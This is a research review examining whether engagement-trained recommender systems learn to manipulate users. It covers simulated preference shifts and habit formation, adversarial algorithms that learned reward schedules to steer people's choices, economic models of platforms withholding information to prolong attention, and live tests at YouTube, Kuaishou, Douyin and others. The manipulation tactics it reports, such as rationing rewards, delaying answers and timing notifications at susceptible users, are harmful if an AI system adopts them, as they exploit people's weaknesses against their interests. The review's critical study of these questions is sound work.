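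The experimenters measured how far each user's choices overlapped with those of the most similar other user, and compared this with the overlap under ideal recommendations. When they trained the recommenders only once, users became slightly more alike and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained the recommenders every round on the latest choices, every system except the random one made users more alike than ideal recommendations would have, with no matching gain in value. Users who got less value generally had choices closer to those of the most similar other user.

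Nobody's tastes changed in this simulation, but the log could suggest that they had converged. The recommender changed which items were easy to reach, then used the resulting choices to estimate people's tastes. A narrowing feed in a real product is therefore not enough to show that the recommender changed people's preferences.

### Users who can form habits

A change in taste is not the same as a habit that works against a person's own interests. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulated users who can develop such a habit. Each user has a habitual system, which repeats actions that have paid off before, and a planning system, which uses a model of the world to work out where actions lead. The user values an action at

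β × (planned value) + (1 − β) × (habitual value),

so a user with a low β acts mostly from habit.

These users move between states representing healthy activity, neutral time, brief social media use, prolonged use and the unpleasant aftereffects of overuse. They can pursue well-being, wait, or seek the immediate reward of the feed. In the example given, a brief session has a 50% chance of becoming a prolonged one. Another set of states allows short visits with little penalty.

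The engagement-only recommender consists of two identical bandit algorithms. Each receives a reward of 1 when the user accepts a recommendation and −1 when the user rejects it. Livella and colleagues tested it on three populations. Most of the available content was addictive for the first, most was non-addictive for the second, and the third had a mixture. They ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each user configuration, and classified behaviour in blocks of 200 steps as healthy, addicted, balanced or uncertain. "Addicted" here isn't a clinical diagnosis, but means choosing short-term rewards too often compared with the user's best long-term strategy.

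Users under the engagement-only recommender mostly ended up addicted when most content was addictive, but gradually left the platform for healthier activities when most of it was non-addictive. Few in either group settled into balanced use.

Livella and colleagues then replaced one of the two modules with one that receives a reward of 1 when the user avoids content and −1 when use is prolonged. This reduced addiction and encouraged balanced use, but over time many users left entirely. Slowing the engagement module's learning helped, because it gave the opposing module time to learn how to discourage long sessions. The best results came from a paired recommender, in which every interaction updates both modules. It substantially reduced addiction across populations and made balanced use more stable, and the benefit persisted when the stock of content grew from 4 options to 16. Livella and colleagues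 say the paired recommender achieved this without sacrificing engagement, but they report their results in words rather than percentages, so the size of any trade-off is hard to judge.

This simulation comes closest to passing the weakness test, because each user's behaviour can be compared with that user's best long-term strategy. It does less well on the other two tests. The experimenters supplied the addictive content, and the recommender only had to learn that users accepted it. They also report no run with random recommendations, so it is unclear how much of the addiction came from the recommender's learning and how much from the presence of addictive content.

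### Language models as users

Other experiments use a language model as the simulated user. The experimenters give it a description of a person and ask it to choose from a list of items. According to *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025), the first framework of this kind for recommenders appeared in 2023, and attempts to reproduce filter bubbles with such users have been limited in depth.

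Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, ran a larger test. They based 4,905 simulated users on Amazon reviews of office products and 19,412 on Amazon reviews of toys. In each of 15 cycles, a recommender showed every user five items, a small language model chose one for the user, and the researchers retrained the recommender on the choices. Every five cycles, the language model also updated each user's profile based on the user's history. Of the four recommenders, two were traditional systems that score each item, and two were generative systems that produce a short code standing for an item.

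The range of categories in each user's list shrank in most cases, though one generative system, OneRec, showed a broader range of toys at one level of detail than it had at the start. Lists also became more similar across users, as measured by the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across the two, averaged over all pairs of users. For office products, similarity ended at 0.223 and 0.138 under the two traditional systems and at 0.108 and 0.064 under the two generative ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that generative systems are generally less prone to this narrowing. The toy data fit that conclusion less well, because OneRec ended with the highest similarity of the four systems, at 0.057.

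These recommenders learned to predict the next choice. None of them planned ahead or received a reward for engagement, so the experiment is an example of feedback loops rather than user tampering. The figures measure what the recommenders showed, not what the users wanted. The users' profiles could change because the experimenters had told the language model to update them.

It is doubtful that language models change as people do. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *PsyBer-Agent* that current models produce realistic short-term reactions but miss fatigue, mood and shifting preferences, which a compulsive tactic would act on. Their simulator adds three internal states that change over time, and its behaviour was closer to the real data than that of simulators relying on a prompt alone.

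Such errors matter more once a recommender trains on simulated users. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), a learned model of users supplies the engagement reward for training. When the experimenters changed a user's past ratings in a favourite category from five stars to one, the predicted engagement changed. They also used the model to simulate the user over ten turns of recommendations. They describe it as a useful stand-in for a reward, not an oracle for human behaviour. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) warns that simulated daily lives may miss rare events and abrupt changes of preference. It adds that improving these simulations is especially important if researchers use them to optimize systems that influence users over time. A recommender trained on simulated users might learn to exploit a quirk that no real person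 has, or miss a weakness that many people share.

### Is the result built into the user?

The main objection to these studies is that the modellers decided in advance that tastes or habits could move, and in which direction. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote a rule that makes partisans more partisan when they see the other side. If the rule had made them more moderate, the learner would not have been rewarded for provoking them. Jiang and colleagues' user drifts to extremes because clicks increase interest, and Livella and colleagues chose how much of the content would be addictive. Krueger and colleagues also programmed interests to grow on their news site. The objection does not apply to Chaney and colleagues, who kept tastes fixed, but their result still depends on how strongly users favour the top of the list.

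The problem remains when a language model plays the user, since somebody still has to describe the person it plays. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) tests how sensitive simulated social networks are to these descriptions, and attributes the networks' polarization to how researchers construct the personas.

Most of the simulations also don't let users leave. Kasirzadeh and Evans's left-wing user sits through a run of unwelcome right-wing articles, whereas a real reader might close the app. Yang and colleagues' users must pick one of the five items offered. Only Livella and colleagues let users go elsewhere, and users did so when most content was non-addictive.

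Still, a rule for how simulated users react doesn't determine what a recommender will do with it. Kasirzadeh and Evans's rule doesn't specify a strategy of losing clicks for a quarter of the session to gain more later. The recommender had to learn from clicks alone that this strategy increased total clicks, and which users it worked on. Comparing recommenders that face the same user is informative for the same reason. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, for example, drift was faster under far-sighted choices. The simulations therefore support the claim that if people do react in these ways, standard algorithms can learn to use those reactions, and some will reinforce them without looking ahead.

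For the strong-left user, replacing the first left-wing article with a right-wing one reduces expected clicks by 0.3. If the user's reaction lasts for the remaining 29 recommendations, the swap increases total expected clicks if it multiplies the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by more than about 1.026. If the reaction wears off after five recommendations, the factor must be above 1.15. A weak reaction is therefore enough if it lasts, but in this simulation it always lasts to the end of the session. Kasirzadeh and Evans recommend that future simulations use effects closer to those measured in real people, and include users whose preferences also change for reasons outside the feed.

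## Would an engagement maximizer arrive at unpredictable rewards and cliffhangers?

The rewards in a feed are unpredictable even when nothing has selected for unpredictability. A recommender can't perfectly predict what a viewer will like, and it must also try unfamiliar items to learn more, so the viewer gets an irregular mix of hits and misses. This variability is a side effect of imperfect prediction, and a system that always predicted correctly would produce less of it.

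Variability is selected if training keeps or increases it because it prolongs use. Selected and incidental variability can look identical to the viewer, but incidental misses should become rarer as the system learns the viewer's taste. A system that had learned to ration its rewards would keep showing items it expected the viewer to dislike while holding back items it expected the viewer to love. An auditor with access to the system's predictions could look for that pattern. A myopic learner gains nothing by holding items back, so rationing would normally require a long-horizon learner or an outer loop that compares whole sessions.

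### Thin rewards and random rewards

Suppose a user leaves after four dull items in a row, and an app has ten good items and unlimited dull ones. If the app shows the good items first, the user sees those ten, then four dull ones, and leaves after 14 items. If it shows three dull items before each good one, the user sees 40 items before the good ones run out, then four more dull ones, and leaves after 44.

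The session is longer because the rewards are sparse, not because they are random. If the app keeps the same average density but randomizes the order, each item has a one in four chance of being good until the ten good items run out. From any starting point, the chance that the next four items are all dull is then 32%, and the average session lasts only about 8.5 items. For a user with a fixed limit, the best schedule spaces good items regularly, so that each run of dull items ends just short of the limit.

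Whether a learner discovers thinning also depends on what the firm counts. If the reward is the number of items viewed, the 44-item session scores higher than the 14-item one. If the reward is clicks and the user clicks only on good items, both schedules earn ten clicks, and any learner that discounts future rewards will rate the shorter session higher because its clicks come sooner. Thinning lengthens the session here only because good items are scarce. An app with an endless supply could hold this user indefinitely by showing nothing else. If a good item is worth 4 to the user and the time spent on each item is worth 1, the user gains 26 from the 14-item session and loses 4 from the 44-item session.

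Random rewards will produce the most engagement only if users react to the pattern of rewards as well as to the current run of dull items. The partial reinforcement extinction effect may be one such reaction. In conditioning experiments, animals and people rewarded only some of the time typically keep responding for longer after the rewards stop than those rewarded every time. They seem to learn to keep going through gaps because earlier gaps ended in a reward.

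That effect alone favours lengthening the gaps more than randomizing them. Suppose the user quits after four dull items in a row, and this limit rises by one each time a good item arrives just before the user would have quit. The app can then use gaps of 3, 4, 5 and so on up to 12 dull items, and the same ten good items hold the user for 99 items in total. This schedule is regular, whereas a random one would sometimes set a long gap before the user had learned to tolerate it.

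Unpredictability helps keep users engaged when they could otherwise recognize a pattern and act on it. Suppose a user has no fixed limit but leaves as soon as an expected good item fails to appear. If three dull items precede every good one, this user notices at item 44 that the good items have run out. If the gaps vary unpredictably between zero and six, with the same average, the user can't be sure until the seventh dull item in a row, which is item 47. Unpredictability therefore adds three items, compared with the 30 added by thinning in the original example. A regular pattern also gives the user a good time to leave, just after a good item, when three dull ones are certain to follow. If the schedule is random and the chance of a good item is constant, no moment is better for leaving than any other.

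Uncertainty itself might also strengthen the urge to continue, as the rat experiments with cues rewarded half the time suggest. A learner could benefit from any of these reactions only if some of its users reacted this way and it had enough information about past gaps.

### Algorithms that learned when to reward people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained algorithms to steer people's choices and then tested them on real people. In the main task, a participant repeatedly chose between two squares and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the algorithm (the "adversary") set whether each square would pay. It was trained to make people choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square in total, so it couldn't make the target pay more often.

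Training the adversary directly on people would have taken too long, so the researchers first fitted a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier steps, to the choices of 484 people who had done a version of the task without this adversary. They then used reinforcement learning to train the adversary against this simulated person, rewarding it whenever the simulation chose the target. They ran the trained adversary on 157 new participants. During each session, the network tracked the participant's choices and passed the adversary a summary of what the person had probably learned.

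Participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. The simulated person chose it 76.4% of the time, so some of the adversary's skill didn't transfer to people.

The researchers inferred the adversary's strategy from simulations. It began by rewarding the target every time. Once the simulated person was choosing the target consistently, it assigned rewards to the other square when the person was unlikely to choose it, which used up the quota, usually without the person seeing those rewards. It then rewarded the target only some of the time, which saved its remaining rewards with little effect on choices. If the person strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated people tried the other square, got nothing and switched straight back. The adversary learned to assign a reward to the other square just after they had left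 it.

The adversary learned these tactics in training rather than being given them. It could only decide, on each trial, whether each square would give a reward. The tactics were specific to the kind of learner it was trained against. An adversary trained against a simple Q-learning algorithm achieved a bias of only 58.1% on the simulated person, and the one trained against the simulated person achieved 55.2% on Q-learners.

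In another experiment, people had to press a key for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one. An adversary chose when the rare symbols appeared, without seeing how the individual responded, and raised the average number of errors to 11.7, from 9.5 under random order. In a further experiment, participants invested money with a trustee over ten rounds, and the adversary decided how much to return. The version trained to maximize its own earnings made generous repayments at first, then cut them sharply and repaid nothing in the last round. When Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method to train an adversary to equalize earnings instead, the gap between the two players was smaller.

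This is good evidence that a learned schedule can exploit regularities in how people learn, but weaker evidence about compulsive use. The adversary maximized how often people chose one square in a session of fixed length, not how long they kept playing. It used partial reinforcement to make a limited number of rewards go further, so the experiment doesn't show that unpredictability held anyone's attention. A system that matches players in a game might control wins and losses in a similar way, but the length of a session there isn't fixed, because players can quit.

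A later result on nearly the same task is evidence against randomness being what sways people's choices. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, launched a competition to find the best way of biasing such choices, and the organizers later tested the entries on 3,521 people. Each entry had to assign 25 rewards to each option over 100 choices. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the winning method, which was based on the idea that people like regularity. It rewarded the target option in an easily tracked pattern whose gaps lengthened step by step. If a participant tried the other option, the pattern stopped and restarted only after they returned to the target.

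Participants chose the target 69.8% of the time, more than under any competing entry. Among people who faced this algorithm, those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28 rewards on average, while the rest earned 24.6. Sticking with the pattern therefore cost them money, so it is hard to describe the bias as good service. However, the algorithm was a designed tactic, and its success doesn't show that regularity works better than randomness in a feed. It combined a pattern with hidden rewards and a penalty for exploring, and its participants, too, had a fixed number of choices.

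### Suspense that an audience enjoys

A cliffhanger rations information instead of good items. In the economic theory of information, a designer controls what other people learn. When the designer should reveal something depends on why people want to know it.

*Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) models an audience that enjoys the process of learning the answer to a question but has no decision to make. An author reveals the answer over a fixed number of periods, and readers update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Suspense depends on the variance of the reader's next belief, so it is high when the next period is likely to change beliefs a lot. Surprise depends on the distance between the current belief and the previous one. Each extra unit of either adds less pleasure than the one before.

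To maximize suspense, the author should withhold the full answer until the last period and keep suspense constant along the way. The reason is that the reader's initial uncertainty fixes the total variance available, and diminishing pleasure makes it best to spread that variance evenly. Take a four-chapter mystery in which the reader initially thinks the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent. If p is the reader's belief in guilt, the remaining uncertainty is p(1 − p), which starts at 0.25 and should fall by 0.0625 per chapter. The policy works out as follows:

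| After chapter | Reader's confidence in the likelier answer | Chance that the next chapter reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 15% |
| 2 | 85% | 9% |
| 3 | 93% | 7% |
| 4 | 100% | none |

Twists become rarer, but each one shifts the reader's beliefs more. Under the policy for maximizing surprise, by contrast, uncertainty can rise as well as fall, beliefs move only a little at a time when there are many periods, and the answer may come out before the end. An author who had promised to follow that policy could be tempted to break that promise.

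In this model, readers enjoy suspense and the author tries to please them, so they would be worse off if the first page named the murderer. A withheld ending therefore isn't compulsive merely because it makes people want to continue. The model also fixes the number of periods in advance, so it can't be used to study how to keep an audience from leaving. Some people may not enjoy waiting, and Ely and colleagues note that other economists have modelled people who prefer to learn everything at once.

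### Holding back what a user came for

The conflict is sharper when people want information for a practical reason, such as choosing between two products, and the platform earns money while they look. Users leave once they have their answer, so the platform gains by delaying it, but nobody would use a platform that never answered. *Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2022) models how a platform would release information under these conditions. The user is rational, knows the platform's strategy, can process information only at a limited rate, and loses a constant amount for each unit of time spent waiting. The platform knows the user's preferences perfectly, can send any signals within that limit, and maximizes the total attention it gets.

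In their worked example, the user chooses between two actions that initially seem equally likely to be right. A right choice is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, and waiting costs 2 per unit of time, say an hour. The platform sends nothing useful until a signal arrives that is correct with probability p. More accurate signals take longer to convey, so they must come less often. If H(p) is the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty (here with natural logarithms), the expected wait is H(½) − H(p), and the value of waiting to the user is

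(2p − 1) − 2 × [H(½) − H(p)].

The user prefers a signal with p of about 0.73, which arrives after about 7 minutes on average and makes waiting worth 0.24. If the platform raises p to about 0.92, the average wait grows to about 24 minutes and the value of waiting falls to 0.02. The user still waits, because that is slightly better than guessing. The platform can raise p a little further until waiting is worth nothing.

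The signal is equally likely to arrive at any moment, so an hour of useless content doesn't change how much longer the user should expect to wait. If waiting was worthwhile at the start, it still is. Hébert and Zhong describe the resulting feed as mostly irrelevant items with a few highly informative ones. This closely resembles a variable reward, and it keeps users engaged even if they make no mistakes, while leaving them no better off than if they had never opened the app.

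But this random schedule is only one of many optimal policies. In Hébert and Zhong's model, every unit of attention is worth the same to the platform, so a mixture of short and very long sessions is as good as similar sessions with the same average length. Some optimal policies also include signals that leave the user more uncertain than before, which is closer to what people usually call a cliffhanger.

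*Attention Capture* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2022) shows when randomness is better. The user in its model also wants to make a good decision and pays a constant cost for waiting, but can process unlimited information. The platform values longer attention, though not necessarily in proportion to its length. Consider a user who is completely unsure between two options and would give up at most ten minutes to learn which is right. The platform can hold this user for ten minutes on average either by promising the answer at exactly minute ten or by revealing it with a one in ten chance every minute.

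The fixed time is best if each extra minute is worth less to the platform than the last, because variation in session length then reduces the total value. The constant chance is best if each extra minute is worth more than the last. For example, if a session of t minutes is worth t², the fixed time yields 100 and the constant chance yields 190 on average, because about 12% of users are still there after 20 minutes. No feasible schedule spreads session lengths more widely than the constant chance. If the platform put the answer further off to create a few very long sessions, users who missed the early answer would leave.

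Advertising may combine the two cases, since viewers may ignore the first few advertisements, then respond strongly, and finally tire of them. The best schedule then gives the answer at a random time up to a certain point, after which any remaining users wait for a fixed time. In every case, the user gets no net benefit. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their policies to unskippable advertisements, each followed by either the content or another advertisement. Because users can't recover the time they have already spent, it is worth continuing even for those who would have done better never to start.

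A fixed waiting time seems to require trust, because at minute ten the platform would gain by delaying again. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the platform can remove this temptation by giving partial answers. In their example, full information is initially worth exactly three periods of waiting. After one period, the platform reveals enough that learning the rest is worth two more periods of waiting, and after the second, enough that it is worth one. The platform can't extend the wait, because the user would leave, and it can't take back what the user already knows. The result looks like a serial that resolves a little in each episode, even though this user doesn't enjoy suspense.

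Koh and Sanguanmoo also analyse users who enjoy suspense and, unlike the readers in Ely and colleagues' model, can leave when they like. The shape of the platform's payoff again determines whether it should provide suspense steadily or at random. The platform may also want to influence the user's decision, for instance because it earns a commission. When the payoffs from attention and persuasion add together and the user has two options, Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the best policy either concentrates on attention or makes a single attempt at persuasion at a fixed time. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024) treats the problem more generally and finds cases in which the best policy combines suspense with news that arrives at random times.

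### Could training find these policies?

These models describe the best policy for a designer who already knows everything relevant about the user, and they contain no training process. Hébert and Zhong say their assumptions represent the state that platforms aim to reach with unlimited data and computing power. A real recommender would have to discover by trial and error that withholding something useful lengthens a session, while other items, users and metrics were also changing.

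A recommender would also have much less control, because it picks from existing items and can't send arbitrary signals. That restriction can protect users. Hébert and Zhong give an example in which a more limited set of signals leaves the user with a positive benefit. In another case, where beliefs can change only gradually, the interests of platform and user can coincide completely, and the user gets the whole benefit. The bleak result depends on the platform being able to withhold rare, decisive information.

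The models don't fit the weakness test neatly either. In each, the user is rational and agrees to wait at every moment, so the platform takes the benefit without exploiting a mistake. Hébert and Zhong note that their mathematics would also describe someone who is mistaken about how valuable the information is. That person would wait for an answer that wasn't worth the time, and the same feed would then be a compulsive tactic.

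No well-known experiment has shown a recommender trained on engagement converging on a variable reward schedule or withheld endings, although a less prominent one may exist. The closest work, *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), optimizes long-term engagement by suggesting breaks. It models a user whose rate of use rises after good recommendations and falls after poor ones, with a hidden level of "interest" that stops use from growing without limit. Such changes in interest could lead a system trained on long-term engagement to space out its content. But a system built to recommend breaks can already interrupt use, so this would not show that training had discovered intermittent rewards.

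A convincing experiment would let a system choose only ordinary items, reward it for session length, and compare it with a system trained on users' later judgements, using the same users and items. If the engagement-trained system delayed items it confidently predicted people would enjoy, and kept doing so after it had learned their tastes, uncertainty could not explain the delay. To show that randomness mattered, the researchers would also have to replay the same number of good items at regular intervals and find that people left sooner.

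To test for cliffhangers, the recommender's stock of videos could include stories in several parts, with nothing in the training objective about their order. The recommender can't cut a video in half, but it could learn to show part one and delay part two. A chatbot has finer control because it writes its own endings, and it could learn to write a teaser word by word. Results from a commercial feed would be harder to interpret, because a recommender there can promote cliffhangers that creators already make.

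## What have recommenders in real products been shown to do?

Several large platforms have trained recommenders on engagement that comes hours or days after a recommendation. Their engineers have published live tests in which these systems raised watch time, return visits or both. The papers contain much less about which videos the recommenders showed, and in which order, to achieve this, or about whether users were glad of the result.

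### Looking further ahead at YouTube

In 2018 YouTube engineers described a recommender trained with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes a choice more likely when a high total reward follows it. The recommender chose each video from a stock of millions. The total reward for each choice reflected what the user did with that video and with later ones over the next 4 to 10 hours.

The system learned from logs that other recommenders had produced, which biased it towards whatever those recommenders tended to show. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation of this problem. There are ten items, worth 1 to 10, and the old system shows the worst one ten times as often as the best. An uncorrected learner mostly recommends items from the middle of the range, because those have the highest product of value and past exposure. A learner that gives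 more weight to choices the old system rarely made finds the best item. On YouTube, a further correction for showing several videos at once raised viewing time by 0.85%. The comparison group had an earlier version of the same learner, so this figure measures the effect of the correction, not the benefit of looking further ahead.

A second YouTube test comes closer to isolating the effect of the time horizon. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* describes three weeks of live traffic on the homepage. For a small share of users, the ranking score included predicted engagement on future visits, while the comparison group's score included only immediate engagement. The two models had the same network design and input features. Users in the long-horizon group consistently had more engagement time per session, and the difference was statistically significant, but the paper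 shows its size only in a graph. The paper also doesn't disclose the limit on how many days of future engagement were counted.

This design largely passes the comparison test, because the catalogue was the same and the main difference was how far into the future the score covered. However, the result doesn't show what the long-horizon model recommended. It may have led people into subjects they enjoyed or favoured videos that end on an unanswered question, and either could have produced the same increase. In the paper's simulations, long-horizon learners recommended content of higher average quality than the myopic learner did, but the researchers had decided how quality affects the simulated users.

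### Training on return visits at Kuaishou

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a learning system that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, trained to shorten the time between a user's visits.

Whenever a user's app requests more videos, separate models predict eight responses to each candidate, including watch time, likes, follows and comments. The learner then sets a weight between 0 and 4 for each predicted response, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted sums. The learner sets new weights at every request, so it could favour long videos early in a session and videos that attract comments later.

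When the user leaves, the system measures the time until the next visit. If T₁ is the gap after this session, T₂ the gap after the next one, and so on, the learner minimizes

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …,

with γ set at 0.95. A gap ten visits further on still counts about 60% as much as the first. Because return times arrive late and also depend on weekends and outside events, the learner receives an additional reward for immediate watch time and interactions.

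Cai and colleagues compared this learner with a standard method of finding good ranking weights. After about 100 days, users in the test group opened the app 0.45% more often, and the number of daily active users was 0.2% higher. The share of users who returned the next day rose by 0.053%. These percentages are small, but Kuaishou has a very large number of users, and it launched the system fully.

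It's unclear from the live test how much of the gain came from the horizon, because the two methods also differed in other ways. But Cai and colleagues varied the horizon in a simulator built from Kuaishou logs. Simulated users returned after an average of 2.001 days when a basic version of the learner counted only the next gap, and after 1.961 days, about 2% sooner, when its γ was 0.9.

The paper treats retention as a reflection of satisfaction. But a person may come back sooner because they enjoyed the last session or because they formed a habit of checking the app, and the reward is the same in both cases. With only eight weights, the learner can't hold back a particular video, although it could alternate between kinds of video if that brought people back sooner. The paper doesn't report how the weights changed during real sessions, so we can't tell whether it did.

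### What newer systems optimize

Newer systems often use reinforcement learning without optimizing for long-term results. OneRec, also from Kuaishou, replaces the usual stages of search and ranking with one model that generates recommendations. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), reinforcement learning on a learned preference score raised watch time by 0.21% in the main app and 0.71% in a lighter version. But in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues argue that such training only aligns the recommender with the model that supplies its reward, rather than optimizing long-term reward. Their own music recommender maximizes the total reward of a listening session, but they tested it only on logged data.

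The OneRec tests also show that the choice of reward strongly affects what people do. In experiments with other training settings, watch time rose by 5 to 6% while the number of videos viewed fell by more than 13%. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares two sources of reward for the next version. Training on a reward model mainly increased interactions such as likes, whereas training on users' actual feedback mainly increased time in the app, which the report calls its most important metric.

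*RecoMind* (2025) reports the largest gain from planning within a session. It compared a reinforcement learning policy with one that maximized only the next response, on a video platform with 40 million users. Under the reinforcement learning policy, people watched 8.85% more videos, and long watches rose by 15.81%. A "long" watch lasted at least ten seconds, so the increase could reflect richer sessions or just more scrolling.

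*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a Kuaishou system trained to optimize how a viewer's relationship with a creator develops. In a test on 20% of short-video users in late 2024, it raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. Pinterest, an app for saving and organizing images, trained a model to predict whether people would come back to what they had saved. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports 0.95 to 1.42% more clicks on such return visits in a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group. A ranking model can therefore be trained to increase later engagement even if nobody describes it as a planner.

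These papers describe systems as they were when tested. YouTube, Kuaishou and Pinterest may run different ones today, because firms often replace their ranking models, and they seldom have to announce the change.

### How a system learns when to send a notification

Notifications give a learner more control over timing than a feed does, because the learner can reach people who aren't using the app. Three companies have described learners that manage notifications in detail: Facebook in *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018); LinkedIn in *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025); and Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, in *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

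| | Facebook | LinkedIn | Douyin |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it chooses | Send or drop | Push message, badge on the app icon, or nothing | Whether to send, and when to consider the user again |
| What earns reward | Interactions and activity | Predicted clicks and actual visits | The user becoming active |
| What costs reward | Each notification sent | High volume | Users switching notifications off |
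| How far ahead it looks | Long term, length not given | A fixed window, length not given | A period such as one day |
| Result in live tests | More activity, no figure given | 0.72% more sessions, 1.68% fewer notifications | 0.28% more active days, 1.91% fewer users switching notifications off |

Facebook's earlier system predicted how likely a person was to click on a notification or interact meaningfully because of it, and sent the notification if the weighted sum of these predictions was high enough. It didn't account for what the person would have done without the notification. The new policy estimates the total future reward from sending the notification and from dropping it, and sends it only if the difference is large enough.

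Suppose Ana would click on a notification with probability 0.6 and Ben with probability 0.2. Ana opens the app several times a day regardless, so a notification raises her expected future reward only from 5.0 to 5.1, while it raises Ben's from 1.2 to 2.0. A policy based on predicted clicks would favour notifying Ana, but the new policy would favour notifying Ben, because the notification changes his behaviour more. This is a sensible way to avoid pointless messages, but it also directs notifications to the people they affect most, whatever the reason for their susceptibility.

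Facebook retrained the policy every day on the responses of people exposed to it, and had it make some exploratory choices. At first, the policy did no better than the old system, but it moved ahead as it learned from the results of its own decisions. Gauci and colleagues used a separate controller to keep the share of notifications sent close to its previous level, so the policy couldn't gain simply by sending more of them.

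Douyin's system also learns when to make its next decision. A planning model considers 100 possible boundaries, such as 20 minutes or three hours, and estimates the probability that the next gap should be longer than each one. It combines these into a single gap. With only three boundaries, at one, two and four hours, and probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the gap would be

(1 × 0.9) + (1 × 0.6) + (2 × 0.2) = 1.9 hours.

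When that time comes, a lightweight filter first discards the request if a push looks unpromising. An execution model then decides whether to send one, based on what the user has done and what content is available. The planning model sets the next gap and the cycle repeats. Certain events, such as a creator the user follows starting a live broadcast, can trigger an extra decision. Fixed rules block pushes for some minutes after the last one or after the user has been active.

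Zhang and colleagues tested the system for 14 days against Douyin's previous method, which planned each user's notifications before the day began. The planning model reduced the share of gaps between notifications that were shorter than 20 minutes by 36% and lengthened the median gap by 26%. The method used to train the execution model also reduced the proportion of users who received more than 30 notifications in a day by 9.3%. The penalty for causing people to switch notifications off probably explains much of these changes. Training that rewarded only visits would have done less to discourage bursts.

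As the day went on, the system's tendency to approve a push rose for usually active users who hadn't yet opened the app, peaking in the evening, and fell for people who seldom used it. The reward helps explain this pattern. A user's first activity of the day earns 1 and later activity earns nothing, so a push is most valuable when a regular user might otherwise miss a day.

This is close to a learned tactic. The engineers gave the system the option to send a push and the goal of daily activity, but the paper describes no rule for notifying regular users in the evening. Active days and notification settings can't show whether the tactic is compulsive. Some people may welcome the reminder, and fewer users switched notifications off. Others may have been about to spend an evening without the app and been drawn back against their better judgement.

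### Is the learned schedule unpredictable?

Users may find the timing of these notifications hard to predict, but the learners don't need to randomize it. Douyin's formula produces the same gap whenever its inputs are the same, and Facebook's policy compares a calculated value with a threshold. Facebook's system also makes exploratory choices, which it needs to learn and which add some randomness. The timing is probably irregular mostly because users can't see the inputs and because friends and creators post at irregular times.

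Irregular timing doesn't make a reward variable unless users are also unsure whether checking the app will be worthwhile. Notifications reduce that uncertainty in one respect, because they show people when something has arrived. Training on clicks also favours messages that people find worth opening. When LinkedIn's engineers set a higher target for clicks, people clicked on a larger share of notifications. Assuming people click on what they value, that makes the reward after a notification more reliable.

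The effect between notifications could be the opposite. Someone who has received a few excellent messages at odd hours may start checking the app in case another has come. Neither Ocejo and colleagues nor the Facebook and Douyin engineers measured this. A test would send the same messages at fixed hours to some users and at irregular hours to others, then compare how often people opened the app without a prompt. To show that training had selected unpredictability, researchers would also need to find that a learned schedule became more irregular than the arrival of new content could explain. The wider spacing at Douyin doesn't show that, because long gaps can be regular.

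### Separating the ranking from the user's own demand

Company tests mostly measure what people do. In their Twitter audit, Milli and colleagues also asked users what they wanted. The mixed ratings suggest that average satisfaction can rise slightly while satisfaction with one kind of content, in this case political tweets, falls. The audit can't show whether months of ranking had already changed what those users wanted.

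Field experiments that remove the ranking measure its effect more directly. In the 2020 experiment, switching users to chronological feeds reduced their time on Facebook and Instagram but did not detectably change political polarization over three months. This is evidence against a large effect on attitudes that reverses quickly. It is weaker evidence about preferences that form slowly, because both groups had already used the ranked feed for years. The experiment measured the effect of stopping use of the ranked feed, which may be smaller than the effect of starting.

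A chronological feed is also an imperfect comparison for a long-horizon learner, because it removes personalization, quality filters and prediction all at once. The Facebook test was more precise because it removed only some quality terms from the ranking. Its early rise in activity later reversed, so the results of a one-month trial would have been misleading. Published results for most of the learned systems in this section cover a few weeks or months, so those systems' effects on use could also change later.

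A team including Homa Hosseinmardi and Duncan Watts studied YouTube by another method, using automated accounts called counterfactual bots. Several bots first watch the same videos as a real user, so that they all have the same viewing history. One bot then keeps copying the user, while the others choose from the recommendations by a fixed rule. The difference between what the first bot and the others watch estimates the effect of the user's own choices beyond that of the recommender.

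On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the bots that copied real users, and the difference was greatest for users who watched a lot of partisan content. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video lost their partisan slant after roughly 30 videos. These results count against the claim that YouTube's recommender was steadily pushing users towards extremes at the time of the study.

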